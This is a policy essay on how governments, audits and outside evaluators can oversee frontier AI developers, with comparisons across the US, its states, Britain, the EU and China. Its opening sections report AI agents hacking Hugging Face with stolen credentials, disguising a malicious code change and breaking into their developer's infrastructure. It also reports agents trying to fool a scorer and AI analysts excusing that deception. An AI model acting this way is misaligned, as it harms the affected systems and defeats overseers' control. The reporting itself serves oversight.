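The team also checked whether it had the right data by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The check was important because OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. A less experienced team might have accepted that first batch, but this one pointed out the gaps in its draft reports. OpenAI twice invited the team back and eventually added a set of 1,196 transcripts.

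OpenAI nevertheless decided what the team could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. They also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which happened after the period under review. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model, and the team couldn't experiment on it. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model as well.

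The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the team's 91-page public report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims.

Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* rejected the word "independent". One argued in a comment on the LessWrong version that OpenAI could invite nobody next time if it disliked the result. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

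That criticism is partly right. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it. But they also worried that a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

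### Audits that developers pay for

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays the auditor and must provide access to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and barring payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be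 lenient. Illinois may also have to decide whether free computing credits, or sales of a product like Watcher, count as a financial interest.

The audit may involve little testing of models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a check on whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the standard is whether the developer has "substantially complied". A developer could therefore pass by running every test it had promised, even if those tests were too weak to find a dangerous capability.

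Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the duty more broadly, as an examination of risks and safeguards. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have developed such standards over decades, but AI evaluators are still working out theirs. The public will see only a high-level summary.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would have CAISSI license private auditors called "independent verification organisations" and require every frontier developer to have one. Developers would presumably still choose and pay their own auditor, and Transformer reports that they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

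A licence is still useful, because the government could withdraw it from an auditor that missed obvious problems. To do that fairly, CAISSI would need people who could repeat part of an audit and tell a careless mistake from a reasonable judgement. With an estimated 20 to 30 staff and its existing testing work, it would struggle to supervise an industry of auditors.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

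In the third design, the developer no longer chooses its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system. The memo compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products as safe.

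This design would deal with the repeat-business problem much better than the other two. An auditor who criticised OpenAI could still get work afterwards, because OpenAI wouldn't choose its auditors. The design's weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or a law made membership hard to avoid.

The federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so a White House that wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure the people who write the accreditation standards or assign the audits, much as it has intervened at CAISI.

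### Where the auditors would come from

All three designs need people with the same skills as government testers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with frontier developers for staff. People who can review a developer's safety arguments could usually work for the developer instead.

The Illinois audits alone might not need many people. If ten developers each needed five specialists for three months a year, the work would occupy 12 or 13 people full-time, about half of METR's technical staff. But it would take far more people if the audits included thorough testing, or if every serious incident led to an inquiry like the one at OpenAI.

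Private evaluators can hire some people whom governments can't. For example, Apollo sponsors visas for its San Francisco office, while CAISI has advertised research jobs only to American citizens. Evaluators can also bring newcomers into the field. METR's recent recruits include graduates of leading PhD programmes and contractors who used to work on its software. If audits provided a steady income, evaluators could hire more junior researchers, many of whom are now leaving fellowships, and train them on routine checks, as accountancy firms do with trainees.

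That would take years because experienced supervisors are scarce. An audit law that takes effect in 2028 will at first mostly move experts between employers, and some of them may come from UK AISI or CAISSI.

### Buying tests instead of audits

Governments can also get outside help with a single task. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover topics such as making and designing molecules, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

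The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied experts to write the questions and PhD-level reviewers to check them. The government and Scale worked under a joint research agreement rather than a purchase contract. Federal laboratories can contribute staff and equipment to such agreements but not money, so Scale presumably bore its own costs. Scale may hope for paid work later, since it told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

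This arrangement adds to CAISSI's expertise without permanently taking staff from other employers. A chemist can write and check questions for a few months and then go back to a laboratory. The benchmark is also reusable, as long as the questions stay out of models' training data.

But someone in government still has to do the risk modelling needed to interpret a score of 67 per cent, and decide whether the result justifies asking for stronger safeguards. Scale also builds tests for private companies, so CAISSI needs enough expertise to notice if a question set happens to suit one of Scale's customers.

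### What AI can do for evaluators

The Hugging Face inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI. Each of the three people working on it would have had to read roughly 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The team therefore used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and summarise what they found.

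Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large part of the data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. The team had too little time to check all of it and expects some errors remain.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human investigator would be unlikely to excuse an attack because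 the attacker's accomplices had approved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, so OpenAI's model was helping to investigate copies of itself. The team saw no sign that the model lied but couldn't rule it out. Readers asked why the team hadn't used Claude or an open-weight model. A model from another developer would be a useful check, though a company might refuse to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. An open-weight model running on the investigators' own computers would avoid that problem, but it would be several months behind the best closed models.

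AI does better when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

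For an overseer, the closest equivalent is probably elicitation or red teaming. An agent could try thousands of ways around a model's safeguards overnight, because it is usually clear when one has worked. People would still have to decide what counts as a dangerous answer and check that the agent hadn't cheated, since the ExploitGym agents spent days trying to fool a scorer.

AI can also help plan experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

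If the same advantage held for safety evaluations, a small testing body could benefit greatly. CAISSI's estimated $680,000 a year for computing, for example, could produce as much evidence as about $1.6 million would if experts planned the experiments. A senior evaluator would still choose the question and check whether the results supported the conclusion.

Judging other people's safety research seems much harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing on only 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the best model did little better than chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reran the test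 on newer models, which scored near chance or, in Astra's case, below it.

The results from *TasteVal* and *TASTE* are compatible, because a model that chooses an experiment soon sees the result and can change course, while a model comparing two proposals has to predict which will be more useful with no result to correct it. Experts often disagree about this too, as their 77 per cent shows, so a low score may partly reflect differences of opinion.

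Reading a safety case is more like the task in *TASTE*. The reader must judge whether a developer's argument is convincing and whether the proposed safeguards address the right risk, often before anyone can see how the safeguards work in practice. An AI tool could list missing tests or find contradictions between a 300-page safety case and its appendices, but on present evidence, a regulator shouldn't let it decide whether the argument is good enough.

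A testing body can check how reliable its AI analysts are by hiding a few transcripts with known deception among the real ones and counting how many the analysts catch. It can also have a person reread a random sample of the transcripts they marked as harmless. But writing realistic examples and recognising the deception that the AI missed takes an experienced evaluator, and a government that relies entirely on outside evaluators won't have one of its own.

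## Which jurisdictions can oversee frontier developers?

The EU and China have the clearest legal powers over frontier developers, and Britain has the largest testing team of known size. The US federal government has few powers written for AI, but most of the leading companies are American and have usually complied with its requests. California can fine developers that break its reporting rules, and New York will soon be able to, but neither state can require developers to let it test a model.

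| Jurisdiction | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Technical staff | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No general AI safety law; has used export controls | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | About 20–30 at CAISSI; other agencies unknown | Restricted since June 2026 for reviews of American models |
| California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No legal right | Unknown | Yearly summary of incidents, without company names |
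| New York (from January 2027) | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No legal right | Unknown | Yearly report |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Auditors see relevant material; the state's own access is unknown | Unknown | High-level audit summaries |
| Britain | None | By agreement; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 | Over 100 | Broad, but some findings stay private |
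| EU | Can demand information, evaluate models, fine companies and order models off the market | Mostly voluntary | Safety unit of about 40, mostly technical | Unknown in practice |
| China | Can keep public AI services off the market | Required for many public services before launch | Unknown | Lists approved services; test results stay private |

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this kind of rule. When large developers release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

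Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use in-house. These summaries give California some information about unreleased models, but the developers write them. The state's attorney general enforces the law in court.

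New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). As in California, companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks, but in New York they will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will handle the filings, and the attorney general can sue for fines. The department has regulated banks' cybersecurity since 2017, so it should have staff who can question a company's security.

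It isn't clear how many technical specialists either state has for this work, or has the money to hire. Routine reading of developers' summaries wouldn't require many. If ten companies each sent California four summaries a year, each member of a three-person team would read about one a month. Noticing what a summary leaves out is much harder. If a developer reported that its in-house agents had caused no serious incidents, an experienced reader might want to see the agents' logs, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect them.

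Both states can recruit from a wider group than CAISSI, the federal testing centre called CAISI until 2026. In *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973), the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that reserved permanent posts in the competitive civil service for citizens. A Canadian researcher with a green card could therefore work for either state, but couldn't apply for the research job that the centre advertised in December 2025. California is especially well placed because the Bay Area has the largest concentration of technical safety staff. There is no sign yet that either state has used this advantage.

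In June 2026, a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could override all three states' frontier laws. The main federal bills now leave stronger state laws in place.

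### China's registration tests

China requires many AI services to pass a safety review before the public can use them. The rule comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. Developers apply to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision.

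In China, the developer tests its own model, or pays someone else to, and submits the results. Officials can then run their own tests. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) describes officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) going to a company's office to carry out the review.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what a model must do to pass. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable, and it must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions.

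In a third test, the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture. Without this test, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all. Reviewers also look at training data. The developer must check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. A national standard replaced TC260-003 in November 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

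These tests measure what a model normally says, which is a poor guide to the worst it can do. A model would score 99.8 per cent if it gave acceptable answers to 998 of the 1,000 questions and working instructions for a nerve agent in the other two. The pass marks don't require testers to try to get round a model's safeguards, as UK AISI's testers do. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering it.

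China has people who study the more extreme risks. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. The laboratory and the academy belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several other institutions. The association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to UK AISI, but it is a network of existing institutions and has no large testing team of its own.

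It isn't clear how often these researchers help with registration reviews, or how many technical staff the CAC has. The CAC could probably recruit more easily than most regulators, since nearly 70 per cent of the leading researchers trained in China now work there. But a specialist who found a serious flaw in a Chinese model might not be free to tell anyone outside the government.

### The federal government and three new bills

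American officials can already delay a model's release, but their legal authority to do so is unclear. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in mid-2026 at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration approved. In an August letter, members of Congress asked the administration which agencies and officials made such decisions and which laws they planned to use (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

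The White House's "SI Force", a taskforce on advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Several companies will therefore be looking for experienced evaluators in the same month, and CAISSI may find it harder to keep its own.

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who would do the testing. The staffing estimates below are rough and don't come from the bills. They assume five frontier developers, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) does, and a full cost of $454,000 per employee, which the Institute for Progress calculated for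 CAISSI.

The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISSI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Placing eight evaluators at each of five developers would take 40 people. Each team could have two specialists in biology, two in cyberattacks and two in loss of control, plus two engineers. Another 25 people to write standards and check results would bring the total to 65, at a cost of about $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's current budget.

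The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. They have published an outline and are still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The commerce secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly. It would at least give the government time to recruit.

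Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which no advanced model could be sold without approval. Private organisations would do the testing, so officials would mainly review their reports. If each developer released six models a year and five specialists spent four weeks on each, the reviews would take 600 weeks of work, or about 14 full-time posts. But companies often release models within days of each other. Three applications in the same month would need 15 reviewers at once, and a shortage of reviewers would delay either the launches or the reviews.

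Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the bills, also relies on private testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan revised in November, could still create a lot of work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, on safety frameworks, on private testers and on what counts as a major change to a model or framework. The under secretary's office would also license the testers and review incident reports. If four people worked on each set of regulations and another 15 did everything else, the office would need about 27 staff and $12 million a year.

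The July bill provided none of that money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, says the bill mentions the office only in its definitions and gives it no funding or special hiring powers. The earlier Great American AI Act would have given CAISSI $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The post also says that Paul Christiano, CAISSI's head of AI safety, had recently left. The November revision may have dealt with some of these problems.

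A government that relies on private testers still needs its own experts, especially in an emergency. Under the July bill, a tester who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then have restricted the model, first for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. If the developer objected, the secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing and perhaps in court. The developer could send a dozen researchers to argue that the test was flawed, and the government would need people who could answer them.

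The July version was also meant to cover companies that spend heavily but sell little. SB 53's strictest rules apply only above $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's second tier would have applied to companies with as little as $50 million in revenue if they had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training and had no customers would still have fallen outside that tier.

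The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test models before release would bind developers only as far as CAISSI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are so few frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. The estimates above support this, since sixty-five people is a lot for CAISSI but fewer than UK AISI already employs.

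Congress has been reluctant to allow even that many well-paid specialists. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bill that would write CAISSI into law, would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove that cap, saying the right number wasn't yet clear, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. If the cap applied to a team of 65, at least 50 would have to accept ordinary federal pay or be hired under some other special scheme.

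Under that bill, testing would stay voluntary and CAISSI would have no power to make or enforce rules. It also couldn't publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. If a company gave CAISSI logs showing that its agents had escaped a test, California might not be able to use them to enforce SB 53. Developers may share more if regulators can't use the information against them, but the rule would be hard to combine with the SAFE AI Act, which relies on test results to decide whether a model can go ahead.

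### How moving researchers could change the table

Developers sometimes open offices where researchers already live. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a Zurich office after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers based there. All three left for Meta about six months later. The office didn't give Switzerland power to inspect OpenAI's models, and Britain doesn't gain a legal right to test Gemini just because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

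A government's legal powers over a company usually depend on where the company sells its products. The EU can fine an American developer whose researchers all live in California, as long as its model is on the European market. A local office could still help in smaller ways, because investigators can visit it and regulators can get to know its staff. However, there is no good evidence that local offices have improved any government's ability to oversee developers.

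There is better evidence that a local pool of researchers helps a testing institute to recruit, as London's did for UK AISI. But a large pool isn't enough. By Zeki's count, Germany alone has more AI researchers than Britain, and the EU AI Office can hire German citizens without a visa, yet the Office's safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical team. Slow recruitment, short contracts and the need to live in Brussels seem to matter more than the number of researchers in the EU.

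Researchers who return from abroad could bring home experience of frontier models, but so far the evidence shows them helping companies and universities. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China from the United States, nine became professors, took senior jobs at technology companies or founded start-ups. Some of the professors may advise the government, but none of the nine is known to have joined a regulator. In Britain the best-known move was a departure, when Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, returned to California.

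Experts also move between public bodies. For example, at least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Such moves don't increase the total number of public testers. Temporary exchanges might help more, because both sides keep what the visitor learns. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISSI exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. Britain and the United States agreed to staff transfers in 2024, but there is little public evidence of how many took place or what they achieved.

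Citizenship and security clearance rules keep some recent immigrants out of government jobs. UK AISI can hire foreign engineers at once, but they usually have to wait years for the highest clearance. In the United States, a research job advertised by CAISI required citizenship, and new green card holders normally have to wait five years to apply for it. Many researchers on temporary visas would wait much longer. The rules are well documented, but no one has counted how many qualified applicants they exclude.

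These rules could also affect outside evaluators. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models to American citizens in June 2026, a British researcher at a San Francisco evaluator would have lost access too. The Gillibrand letter asked whether the administration would again use export controls this way against foreign nationals already living in the United States. About two-thirds of top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign workers, so a lasting restriction could keep many of the people best able to test American models from testing them. This is only a plausible risk for now, since the June restriction lasted less than three weeks.

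### Do more researchers mean more oversight?

A larger AI research workforce does not lead directly to stronger public oversight, though politicians sometimes treat attracting researchers as a way to gain influence over AI. The United States has more than six times as many AI researchers as Britain, by Zeki's count, but only a fifth to a third as many government testers. Relative to the number of researchers in each country, Britain has roughly 20 to 30 times as many testers.

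Recent migration doesn't explain the difference either, since the United States gained about five times as many AI researchers that way in 2025 as Britain did. Money and hiring rules explain it better, because UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and can hire foreigners. Two countries can't establish a general rule, but they show that an inflow of researchers doesn't produce a strong testing body on its own.

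Oversight capacity depends on legal and political power as well as staff numbers. Britain had the larger team, but the United States had more of this power because the companies were based there. In September 2026, the White House persuaded American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

Talent can still give a government power, but more slowly and less directly. Researchers gather in one place and found companies there, and its government then has authority over them. The histories of the Bay Area and China both fit this account. Yang Zhilin, for example, returned to China from Carnegie Mellon to start Moonshot AI, which Chinese regulators can now keep off the domestic market. But money, chips and customers also affect where companies grow, and nobody has separated their effects from the effect of talent.

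Britain lost some of this benefit when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after the company was founded in London. Britain kept many of the researchers, some of whom later helped to build its institute, but the company's owner is in California. A government that wanted more oversight within two or three years would get it sooner by paying for testers and passing a law on access than by waiting for new arrivals to found a company like DeepMind.
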